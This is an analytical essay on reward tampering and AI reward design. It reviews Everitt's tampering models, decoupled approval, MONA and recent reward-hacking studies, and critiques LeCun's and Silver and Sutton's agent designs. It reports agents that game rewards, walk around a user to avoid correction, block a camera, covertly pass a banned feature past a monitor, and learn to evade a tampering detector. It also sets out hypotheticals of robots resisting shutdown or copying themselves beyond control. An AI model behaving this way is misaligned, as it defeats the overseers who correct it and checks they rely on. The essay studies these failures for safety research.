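Burns and colleagues measured how accurately a student could learn to predict people's preferences, but they didn't train a chatbot to satisfy the student. A high score on their measure therefore doesn't show that the student would make a safe reward function. The brain's steering subsystem has two jobs: it labels spiders for the Thought Assessors, and it rewards a learner that keeps looking for more reward. The reader who compared the brain to a GAN in 2025 was worried about the second job.

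Anthropic has since tried to protect the scoring. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on one fault in a model at a time, while a separate evaluator kept the test data away from them. Anthropic argues that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark shows whether a repair has worked, whereas a person might overlook an agent's errors. This is reasonable for honest errors, but the agents in April gamed an objective benchmark, so keeping the test data out of reach probably matters at least as much as having one.

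### Which reward function scores the future?

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the second condition mathematically. They wanted designs that would stay safe however capable the agent became, so they asked when an agent would benefit from tampering and set aside whether it could succeed. They distinguished altering the reward function from altering its inputs. A self-driving car alters the inputs if it exploits a GPS fault to appear to have arrived.

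Suppose an agent can either do honest work or rewrite its reward function. Honest work scores 10 under both the current function and the altered one. Tampering scores 100 under the altered function but 0 under the current one, because no work gets done.

| Plan | Score by the function in force afterwards | Score by the current function |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 | 10 |
| Tampering | 100 | 0 |

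A standard reinforcement learner maximizes the reward it will receive in the future, even if its reward function has been altered by then. It expects 100 from tampering and 10 from working, so it tampers. An agent that scores possible futures with its current reward function gives tampering 0 and working 10, so it works. In symbols, let Sₜ be the state of the world at a later time t, and Θₜ the reward function installed at that time. At the present time k, the standard agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over the future, while the other agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where Θₖ is the current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace the second design to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for programs that could rewrite their own code.

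The second agent may predict that tampering would bring it 100 points, but it doesn't value those points, much as Byrnes knows what cocaine would do and isn't tempted. In Byrnes's account, plans are judged by learned values, which a single accidental dose can change. Everitt's agent judges plans by its current reward function, so an intense experience wouldn't make it favor tampering. But if an accident altered that function, the agent would judge later plans by the altered version.

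An agent that sticks to its current reward function causes trouble when that function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there, but the agent starts with a reward function that gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function.

Suppose the grid contains two rocks and one diamond. If the agent avoids the user, it can deliver both rocks and score 2. If it meets the user, it will want diamonds from then on and will deliver the diamond, which its current reward function scores at −1. So it walks around the user and collects the rocks. (A standard agent would change the function so that both objects counted as +1, then collect everything.) The agent treats correction the same way as tampering, because either would make its future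 self work for something it doesn't value now. This is value lock-in, and it comes from the same feature that kept the agent from tampering in the first example.

One solution is to have the agent plan as though its current function will never change. It then expects to deliver two rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it takes the direct route, meets the user, and ends up collecting the diamond. This works only because the agent is wrong about its own future. Because it is indifferent to changes in its function, it also won't protect that function from accidental ones. Nor does it prepare for being corrected, so it may spend hours moving rocks that it will later have to take away.

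In another approach, the agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed goal that it can't alter. In the grid, the agent goes straight to the user to find out what to collect. Faking the evidence would only mislead the agent, so it gains nothing by doing so. However, it may want the information badly enough to interrogate the user by force, and it may ignore a correction that it wrongly considers uninformative.

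Protecting the reward function does not protect its inputs. If the function counts the diamonds that a camera can see, an agent can tape pictures of diamonds to the lens and get full reward, even under its current function. Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's 2012 suggestion to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that has taped a picture to its own lens still knows that there is no diamond. Byrnes gives a similar example in people, of a woman who feels bad because she believes her friend is ill. Hibbard's remedy also has the weakness that Byrnes worries about. The reward function has to read the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent gains if it finds a state of mind that the function misreads.

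These results rest on diagrams of cause and effect. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through the reward function, to the quantity the agent is maximizing, the agent has no reason to alter the function. The diagrams omit, for example, how others react to the agent's reward function, but a real agent might change its goals to convince others that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also say that preventing tampering doesn't solve the problem of writing a good reward function.

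### Rating actions that the agent didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, implemented some of this theory at DeepMind. They assumed the agent could interfere with every kind of feedback it received. In their method, a supervisor rates actions with the long-term consequences in mind, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest expected rating. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It performs one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

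Suppose the supervisor would rate working at 10 and pressing a button at 0, but pressing the button adds 100 to any rating that arrives at that step. An ordinary learner requests a rating for the action it has just taken, so it gets 10 for working and 100 for pressing, and soon does nothing but press. A decoupled learner that presses half the time gets an average of 10 + 50 = 60 when it requests a rating for working, and 0 + 50 = 50 when it requests one for pressing. The button raises both averages by 50, so working stays 10 points ahead and the learner gradually stops pressing.

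This holds only if the tampering affects every rating in the same way. If the button raised only the ratings of button-pressing, the same learner would get 10 for asking about work and an average of 50 for asking about the button, and would learn to press it. Uesato and colleagues admit that their assumption is too strong for many real situations.

In tests of the method, agents collected apples in a simulated 3D world. The feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could push. Each approval method had two versions, which used different learning algorithms.

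| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Feedback out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks and still did so in 6% of episodes, so one would expect a rate of about 6% from clumsiness alone. Most of the improvement came from using approval and looking only one step ahead. Decoupling then removed much of the tampering that remained.

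Penalizing detected tampering did not prevent it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering and tested it on a standard agent that had never encountered the detector. The detector caught every episode of tampering. They then trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector fired, and stopped the episode if the detector's confidence was fairly high. This agent could benefit from the detector's mistakes, and it eventually learned to tamper in a way the detector missed, doing so in 46% of episodes.

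Uesato and colleagues describe decoupled approval as robust to relative scale, in Garrabrant's sense, because the supervisor never needs to recognize tampering. But the supervisor still has to judge the long-term consequences of each action correctly. In the experiment, the ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. A supervisor much weaker than the agent couldn't provide them, so decoupled approval addresses tampering with the supervisor but assumes the supervisor is capable enough to rate the agent's actions.

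### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, focuses on plans in which an early step makes a later reward easier to get dishonestly. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary learner credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, whereas a MONA learner credits it only with the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will turn out to be. The agent can still work toward distant goals, as long as the overseer can see the point of each step.

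In the simplest of the three MONA experiments, an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game once it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both and earn 2 points. Blocking the camera earns nothing at the time, but an ordinary learner credits that move with the extra point that comes later, so it learns to block the camera. A MONA learner gets credit for blocking the camera only if the overseer approves of it, and it learned to push in a single box, as intended.

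In the second experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests it had never seen. The MONA version had a lower measured score but wrote better programs, even though both versions had received the same feedback.

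In the third experiment, a language model summarized loan applications and then used its own summaries to decide on them. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalized any summary that mentioned it. The model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never set off the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's decisions changed. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without that information, and its decisions stayed the same when the nationality changed.

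The monitor seems to have made little difference to the loan result, so this is probably not another case of a learner evading a monitor under pressure. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet it still conveyed the information covertly. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

MONA works only if the overseer judges each step before seeing the result. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion with the score that a fixed copy of the model went on to achieve, the model began using nationality again. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear, and an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step.

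A MONA agent also can't easily learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players at first thought was a blunder, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a MONA agent would ever have found it. They don't recommend MONA for 2025 systems, but they expect it to matter more when AIs are much more capable than people.

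The brain does almost the reverse, since its ground-truth signals come after the event and learned forecasts then assign credit to earlier steps. No innate circuit could judge in advance whether studying calculus is a good idea. A brain that worked like MONA would be much less likely to develop elaborate schemes for getting around its own drives, but it would be limited to plans whose value the brainstem could recognize, so a large cortex would be of little use.

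### What trained models have done

When a model grades itself, the supervisor is as capable as the learner, so this setup is a good way to test the effect of the learner's access to its reward without a gap in capability. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models on three tasks and, in one condition, used each model's grade for its own work as its reward. If the top grade is 1 and honest work earns at most 0.4, a model gains at least 0.6 by giving itself the top grade, regardless of the quality of its work. When one of the models wrote summaries and its own grades set its reward, its average reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an outside grader, the same model reached an accuracy of about 0.20.

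Equal ability evidently did not prevent inflated grades. But the models also overrated their summaries when the grades didn't count. The gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.55 in that case and 0.92 when the grade was the reward, so the reward explains less than half of the larger gap. Africa and Ting measured accuracy by comparing each summary with a reference text, which can give a decent summary a low score. Models inflated their grades much less when classifying film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong. In arithmetic, one model inflated its grades while keeping an accuracy of 0.75, so a learner can tamper with its reward and still do the task.

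Learners can also influence a supervisor while it is still being trained. To build a reward function for a chatbot, developers often ask people to compare pairs of its answers, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, point out that the chatbot writes the answers being compared. They deliberately built a chatbot whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". The judges cared only about quality, but the reward model learned to reward the word as well. Even between answers with similar content, it scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time. After the chatbot was trained on this reward, the share of its answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%.

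The same thing happened, to varying degrees, with nine other biases, including promoting a brand and talking about self-preservation. When Hahm and colleagues made the biased and unbiased answers equally good, the bias didn't grow. They didn't find a model doing this on its own. The bias grew even without a corrupted supervisor, when they selected answers with outside reward models that didn't reward the bias itself, because the best answers happened to be biased.

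Much of the research in 2026 is about what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. In 2024, Anthropic had studied in an artificial setting how gaming a task might develop into reward tampering. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) distinguishes a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, from a general tendency to do whatever one believes will be rewarded. The researchers measured this tendency by training copies of a model on documents that gave them different beliefs about the grader, then comparing how much their behaviour differed. Two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks were more sensitive to these beliefs than the originals.

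That result bears on Byrnes's distinction between knowing about a reward and wanting it. Unlike a model that has learned one trick, a model that adjusts its behaviour to whatever it has read about the grader can act on a reward it has never received. Byrnes's example of a person who reads about cocaine and feels nothing would be a poor analogy for such a model. But the increase in two models doesn't show the extent of this behaviour.

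It is also unclear whether learning to cheat makes a model misbehave in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that other misbehaviour increased at about the time models learned to cheat, and didn't increase in models that never learned to. The increase was much smaller when the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable. This suggests that some of the harm comes from how the model interprets the cheating, and not from the cheating itself. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports models that learned to cheat, sometimes in new ways on new tasks, without becoming broadly misaligned.

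Good behaviour taught beforehand may not last. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training models to have a particular character and then rewarding them for cheating on coding tasks. The character training didn't prevent them from learning to cheat.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a general reason to expect such results. If breaking a rule brings more reward on average than following it, even after penalties for getting caught, training teaches a model to treat the rule as an obstacle. The model can still explain the rule correctly when asked, and may follow it in situations that look like a test of its values. Baum concludes that more training can make a model less safe, because the model gets better at avoiding the monitor.

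The latest reports from industry are mixed. Anthropic said in 2026 that its pre-release checks hadn't warned of one model's serious misbehavior in a cybersecurity test, and that this kind of cheating gets harder to reduce as models advance. In December, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is good news if the tests catch most of the cheating. But Uesato's agent would also have seemed to improve to anyone relying on the detector it had learned to evade.

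## Designs by LeCun and by Silver and Sutton

Most of the learners in the last section were small experiments, but some leading researchers have published plans for a complete agent, with a powerful learner and a separate source of reward. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, published one in 2022. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, published another in 2025. Byrnes agrees with them that powerful AI will probably work something like this, but he thinks both plans, as written, would produce an AI that doesn't care whether people live or die.

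### LeCun's six modules

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) describes an agent with six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A world model predicts what will happen next, or what would happen if the agent took certain actions. An actor proposes the actions. A cost module measures the agent's "discomfort" as a single number, which the agent tries to keep low. A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

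Cost is like reward with the sign reversed, so pain has a high cost and pleasure a low or negative one. The total cost of a state s is

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

IC is the intrinsic cost, and each of its terms is an innate drive. LeCun suggests terms for hunger (for a robot, a low battery), pain, curiosity, enjoyment of human company and discomfort at human pain. TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost. The u's and v's are weights that the configurator sets.

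To plan, the actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up C over those states. The actor adjusts the actions to lower the total and repeats this until it finds a good plan. It carries out only the first step or two before planning again. The critic learns from the memory by making a forecast for an old state and comparing it with the intrinsic cost that followed. If the forecast is 0.2 and the cost was 0.8, the squared error is 0.36, and training reduces this error.

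The intrinsic cost does roughly the job that Byrnes gives to the steering subsystem. However, LeCun compares it to the amygdala, and Byrnes puts most of the amygdala in the learning subsystem.

### What a fixed cost protects

LeCun says the intrinsic cost "must be immutable and not subject to learning", because otherwise the agent's behaviour could drift or collapse. If the intrinsic cost does stay fixed, training can't weaken the agent's drives and the agent can't delete them.

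An agent might well want to delete one of its drives. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), where RL is short for reinforcement learning, Byrnes points out that a part of the reward function that has never been active usually has no effect on what the agent wants now. A robot with a drive against causing pain doesn't yet mind causing it if it has never seen anyone in pain. If it were clever enough, it might remove that drive in advance because the drive could get in its way later. LeCun's lock would prevent this, unless the robot could get around it by building a second robot without the drive.

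The lock covers the drives but not their weights. Suppose a care-home robot has the task of cheering up a resident. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives violating hard-coded constraints as an example of an intrinsic cost, so suppose also that entering a room uninvited costs 1. A card game costs 0.3 in battery power, and the resident's happiness counts as −0.6. With every weight at 1, going in uninvited to play cards costs 0.3 − 0.6 + 1 = 0.7. Waiting outside costs 0, so the robot waits. If the configurator then cuts the constraint's weight to 0.1 to focus on the task, the same visit costs −0.2, and the robot goes in.

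LeCun warns that complex adjustments to the intrinsic weights could make the basic drives hard to control, including those that act as safety guardrails. But he leaves open how the configurator would learn, and calls it the most mysterious part of his proposal. The brain seems to handle at least one such weight more safely, since the salt-starved rats couldn't choose how much salt mattered. LeCun suggests that the configurator corresponds to parts of the prefrontal cortex, which on Byrnes's map would put the weights under the learner's control. A designer could lock the weights of the safety constraints as well, and I see no good reason not to.

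Protecting the inputs is harder. A reader of Byrnes's pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes the agent's own representation of the world as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this representation keeps changing as the agent learns, and asked how a fixed module could keep interpreting it. A pattern that stands for a smile this year might stand for something else next year, and the drive would then reward the wrong thing even though its code hadn't changed. In Byrnes's theory of the brain, Thought Assessors avoid this problem because they keep learning too. Another reader suggested slowing the world model's learning until everything else could keep up, perhaps so much that its higher levels barely changed in five years. That might work, but it would prevent much of the learning the design is meant to allow.

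LeCun's design also makes the drives easier to exploit than they are in a brain. Every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to a plan would affect its cost. LeCun's actor can work backwards through the drive that detects joy to find what would satisfy it best. A GAN's generator gets this kind of detailed information, but an animal doesn't.

LeCun adds that the cost can send such corrections into the perception module and the world model, for learning as well as planning. He wants the world model to learn mainly by prediction. But if the cost also trained it, the agent might start to perceive whatever felt good, like the imaginary brain that saw the ocean everywhere.

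### The robot and the laughing audience

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that several of LeCun's drives work against human control. A robot that dislikes having a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. It might charm its owners, or arrange to recharge without asking them. Pain and curiosity cause similar problems. Leaving these drives out wouldn't help much. Curiosity may be essential for learning, and even an AI that only wanted to design a better solar cell would have reason to gather resources and keep people from switching it off.

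LeCun hopes other drives will make the AI kind, but he describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how engineers would build them. Byrnes imagines people watching video from the robot's camera and scoring each frame from 1 to 10 for joy, praise, company and pain. A neural network learns to predict the scores, and the engineers then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. An AI could get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It could also edit films of happy people until some strange texture scored higher than any real face. Byrnes doesn't claim the AI would necessarily drug people, since he isn't trying to get heroin himself, but he sees no strong reason to expect that it wouldn't.

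For the care-home robot, a card game that the resident has agreed to costs 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Watching a television comedy with a laughing audience uses less power, which costs 0.1, and the joy detector might score the audience at −0.9. The total would be −0.8, so the robot would choose the television, and making the intrinsic cost immutable would not prevent this. But the staff would soon notice and have the detector repaired. The robot would be useless, but it would be dangerous only if it could foresee the repair and act to prevent it. Byrnes's argument therefore requires a very capable planner as well as a bad detector.

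The critic can also be wrong. Suppose sweets have always made the residents smile, so the critic forecasts a cost of −0.7 for giving one of them a whole tray. She is diabetic and becomes ill, so the real cost is 0.5. The squared error is 1.44, and the critic learns a lot from it. In comments on his 2025 post about Silver and Sutton, Byrnes accepts that an agent that keeps learning will correct most mistakes like this, because a situation stops being unfamiliar once the agent has been in it. His exceptions are actions that can't be undone and situations that the agent deliberately avoids. If the robot plans to copy itself onto a computer that nobody else controls, it doesn't help much for the critic to learn afterwards that the plan was bad.

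Byrnes thinks the AI's motives deserve special attention, even in a sketch like LeCun's paper, which treats every part of the agent briefly. If researchers work out everything else first, they may know how to build a capable, selfish AI before anyone knows how to build a kind one. I agree, because the modules that make LeCun's agent capable don't depend on its drives being good. A reader suggested that LeCun could get a better detector by first training a network on large amounts of video of human body language. Byrnes replied that he had already assumed engineers would use the best training methods available. The difficulty comes later, when a clever agent starts searching for the detector's errors.

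### Rewards from measurements

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years, rather than from human text. They complain that AI developers usually ask an expert to judge an action before anyone has seen its results. An agent that learns from such judgments can't discover strategies the experts don't appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's results. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can give the agent better information than an expert who has only read the recipe.

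This is nearly the opposite of MONA, in which an overseer rates each step in advance. Byrnes points out that MONA's designers, who were Silver's colleagues, see danger in an AI's ability to find good strategies that people can't follow, while Silver and Sutton see that ability as the goal.

A single measurement would be a poor guide to what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest letting a neural network choose and combine several. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might use heart rate, sleep and the number of steps taken. In a simple version, which they don't write out themselves, the reward is

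R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where the x's are measurements and the w's are weights that the network picks. The user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton call the arrangement bi-level optimisation, with user feedback as the goal at the top level and the measurements as the goal below it. A little human feedback could then direct a great deal of independent learning.

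Silver and Sutton argue that this lets people correct a bad reward function by trial and error. If an agent that makes paperclips begins to worry people, their concern can change its reward before it uses up the Earth's resources. People similarly revise the goals they set for each other when somebody games them. Silver and Sutton say that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in. They also think that real-world trials, such as those for new drugs, will limit how fast such AI can improve itself.

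LeCun's design has a fixed reward function, which is hard to tamper with but keeps any mistakes it contains. Silver and Sutton's design lets people correct mistakes, but this gives the agent a reason to influence the people who correct them.

### A wristband on the dog

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, lists ways for an agent to satisfy such rewards without doing what the user wanted. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or bribe whoever marks the user's Spanish exam. If the reward includes the user's feedback, it could force the user to give good feedback. Byrnes adds that adjusting the weights, even a hundred of them, wouldn't help if every possible setting led to bad behaviour.

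We can test this on a man who asks for help sleeping better. His wristband records his sleep and his steps, and the agent can give advice and control a household robot. At first the reward is the number of hours of sleep recorded. After a complaint, the network adds half a point for every thousand steps.

| Plan | Hours of sleep recorded | Thousands of steps recorded | First reward | Reward after the complaint |
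|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular bedtime | 7 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| Sleeping pills | 9 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Wristband on the dog | 12 | 10 | 12 | 17 |

An agent that considers only bedtimes and pills will recommend pills at first. When the man feels groggy and complains, the reward changes, and the regular bedtime then scores 11 to the pills' 10. This correction works, and it is the kind that Silver and Sutton have in mind.

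An agent that thinks of using the dog will have the robot move the wristband to it. The wristband will then record more sleep and more steps than under either honest plan, so this plan scores highest whatever positive weights the network chooses. The engineers could add another measurement, but the agent would then look for a plan that did well on that too. The danger in Byrnes's snake pit is therefore real, but whether a set of weights is safe depends on how many plans the agent can think of and carry out. For a limited agent, many of the settings may be fine.

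Correction also becomes less reliable when the agent can predict it. In the earlier example without the dog, if the man complains after one night on pills, the agent gets 9 for that night and 7 for each of the next 29, a total of 212 measured by the original reward. If it finds a way never to ask him how he feels, he stays on the pills and it gets 30 × 9 = 270. An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function therefore gains 58 by not asking. Everitt's agent avoided feedback for the same reason when it walked around the user. A standard learner would have a different reason to interfere, because it would gain by steering the man's feedback toward whichever reward was easiest to earn.

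Silver and Sutton could reply that a young agent would be too weak to get away with this. It would get bad feedback whenever it tried, and by the time it was powerful it would have learned to care about what its user wanted. Byrnes expects it to learn to want the feedback itself, and this may be the main disagreement. In his 2026 FAQ, he argues that an AI that gets a reward whenever its supervisor smiles will probably come to want smiles rather than to be nice, because smiles are a simpler idea, come closer in time to the reward and predict it better. He also expects the usual cycle of testing and repair to keep working, and making money, for a long time before it fails. I find his argument more convincing than the reply, though nobody has tested either on an agent that powerful.

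On a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would change course if its paperclips began to distress people. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes objects that an agent could also reduce signs of distress by stopping people from showing it. Sutton replied to Byrnes's post on X, and Byrnes answered him there. In an earlier talk, Sutton had asked whether people were projecting their fears onto AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes points out that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* is itself about AIs that don't exist yet, so Silver and Sutton evidently think people can reason about them.

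### What people have built

In both designs, the parts that make the system capable have advanced further than the parts meant to make it safe. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model of the kind LeCun had proposed. It learned from more than a million hours of video, and a version with some extra training on robot data could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects. It scored each plan by how much the predicted result differed from a picture of the goal. That is a sensible way to plan moving an object, but it includes none of the innate drives that LeCun proposed. LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which works on world models.

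Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks each step. A proof checker provides a grounded reward that is very hard to fool, much like AlphaZero's rule for checkmate. Sleep and happiness have no such checker, so AlphaProof's success is little evidence about the part of the plan that Byrnes criticizes. Silver has left DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue reinforcement learning.

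Byrnes wrote in July 2026 that many companies were trying to build AGI by reinforcement learning and planning, and that no one yet knew of a reward function that would make such an AGI friendly.

### Do language models make these designs irrelevant?

Nobody may need to build these designs if language models can do everything they promise. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that imitating people probably couldn't produce superhuman ability in many important subjects, because new theorems and breakthroughs aren't in the existing human data. Byrnes agreed that language models wouldn't be central to the most powerful AI. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he expected a bigger change of method than the one that brought in transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots. He argued that people can invent language, science and technology from scratch, and that a future AI would do so with the same algorithmic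 tricks as the brain.

Results from late 2026 make the stronger forms of this view hard to defend, because AI helped prove theorems that weren't in anyone's training data. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

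It is less clear whether imitation deserves the credit. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that language models still get most of their ability from human text. One reader took from it that imitation teaches a model something with every word, whereas reinforcement learning needs vastly more text to teach it anything new and may mainly improve its sense of when to use what it already knows. If Byrnes is right, imitation has taken AI much further than Silver and Sutton expected. If most of the models' ability instead comes from reinforcement learning, his warnings about reinforcement learning apply to language models too.

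Byrnes's reassurance about today's chatbots depends on imitation. In 2025 he wrote that when a chatbot seems kind, one can mostly take this at face value. He also noted that models behaved a little more ruthlessly as reinforcement learning contributed more. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), the interviewer raised a similar question after finding that the coding agent Claude Code had become surprisingly capable but stayed friendly and willing to accept correction. Byrnes's view would explain the friendliness, but only while imitation dominates.

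His forecast that brain-like AGI will replace language models depends even more on the limits of language models, and so does the urgency of his work on reward functions. But the arguments about the joy detector, the wristband and the agent that avoids correction don't depend on any claim about language models, and they would apply to LeCun's agent even if nobody ever needed to build it.

One of Byrnes's smaller predictions can already be checked. In April 2025, a reader asked him about the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI model trained partly by reinforcement learning. Byrnes called it a minor problem that companies would correct "in the very near future without any new ideas". Cawley reported in December 2026 that the newest models cheat far less on complex tasks, but that was twenty months later, and Anthropic's checks had missed a serious failure in the meantime. Byrnes seems to have been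 too optimistic about how easily companies could fix even the systems he worried about least.

Language models could be combined with the other designs. Byrnes reads Silver and Sutton as proposing an agent that gets nearly all its behaviour from reinforcement learning. But they also want to keep the broad abilities gained from human data, and they allow a language model to help with planning. An engineer could start with a chatbot that already had some human decency and then train it for years on grounded rewards. Byrnes's arguments apply less to such an agent, because it wouldn't have to get all of its kindness from the reward function. It would have to keep the kindness it started with, though, and it might not, given that some models learned to cheat on coding tasks despite their character training.

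## Byrnes's two routes to a safe brain-like AGI

Byrnes has no reward function to replace LeCun's or Silver and Sutton's, but *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (2022) describes his two ideas about where to look for one. The designers of a "controlled AGI" decide what it should want, such as to invent a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and try to give it exactly that desire. The designers of a "social-instinct AGI" instead copy the innate drives behind human kindness and let the AGI form its own goals from them, as people do.

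Byrnes recommends working on both routes, because nobody knows whether either is possible and they could support each other. For example, a solar-cell AGI might be safer with some compassion, in case its designers overlooked something. He is more hopeful about social instincts, partly because kind people exist and nature contains no example of a controlled AGI. Either type of AGI would probably also need curiosity, which he called generically dangerous in a talk to the research group EleutherAI.

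### Choosing what the AGI wants

In people, Thought Assessors predict things like goosebumps and stress hormones, which don't help judge a plan for a solar cell. In a controlled AGI, Byrnes would have them predict whether a plan is honest, whether it is helpful and perhaps whether it will produce a better solar cell. The steering subsystem would then combine these predictions into a reward.

Simply adding up the three scores would be risky. Suppose a careful plan scores 0.7 each for honesty, helpfulness and solar cells, for a total of 2.1. A plan to rob a rival's laboratory that scores −1, 0 and 5 would beat it with a total of 4. If the steering subsystem capped each score at 1 and rejected any plan with a negative score, the careful plan would win. Byrnes suggests limits of roughly this kind but hasn't worked out the details.

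The Thought Assessors would also need ground truth to learn from. People could label videos second by second, marking where someone is being honest or helpful. But an AGI that learns to recognise Alice deceiving Bob in a video hasn't learned to dislike deceiving people itself, just as many humans who can spot a lie don't mind telling one. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem and has little hope for the one solution he has thought of. People could instead label the AGI's own actions, but they could mark only the lies they noticed.

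*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023) proposes a shortcut in which the programmers would find the AGI's own concept of human flourishing and edit its learned values to make that concept extremely appealing. Byrnes thinks the AGI wouldn't then fool itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge that idea by its current values. In the same way, someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain is about to blow it up wouldn't arrange to believe that the moon is a paper circle on their ceiling, because they value the real moon.

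A commenter replied that people fail at this all the time. The moon argument seems to rule out deliberately choosing a false belief, but the novelist who left his manuscript in a drawer never did that.

The shortcut's bigger problem is that the AGI's concept of human flourishing would be a bundle of learned associations, which no possible future would match perfectly. A very powerful AGI would look for the closest match it could produce. Byrnes imagines it stopping society from ever changing, or replacing people with an endless game of The Sims, which would match the concept poorly, but perhaps better than anything it could do with real people. He says the future might also turn out pretty good, but he has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023.

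A simple monitor might help by detecting when the AGI's concepts no longer fitted the situation and giving a negative value to whatever the AGI was planning. The AGI would then do nothing when in doubt, which is fairly safe except in situations where inaction is dangerous, such as flying a plane. But if the AGI was nearly always in doubt, its programmers would make the monitor less sensitive until the AGI became useful, and by then the monitor might miss dangerous plans.

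### Giving the AGI human drives

The steering subsystem of a social-instinct AGI would contain something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says he would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's pain and pick fights. The AGI would need detectors for faces and voices, which engineers can already build, and a way to identify which of its concepts represent human emotions. It would learn from videos and from conversations in which people reacted to what it did. Its programmers could choose whose approval it cared about.

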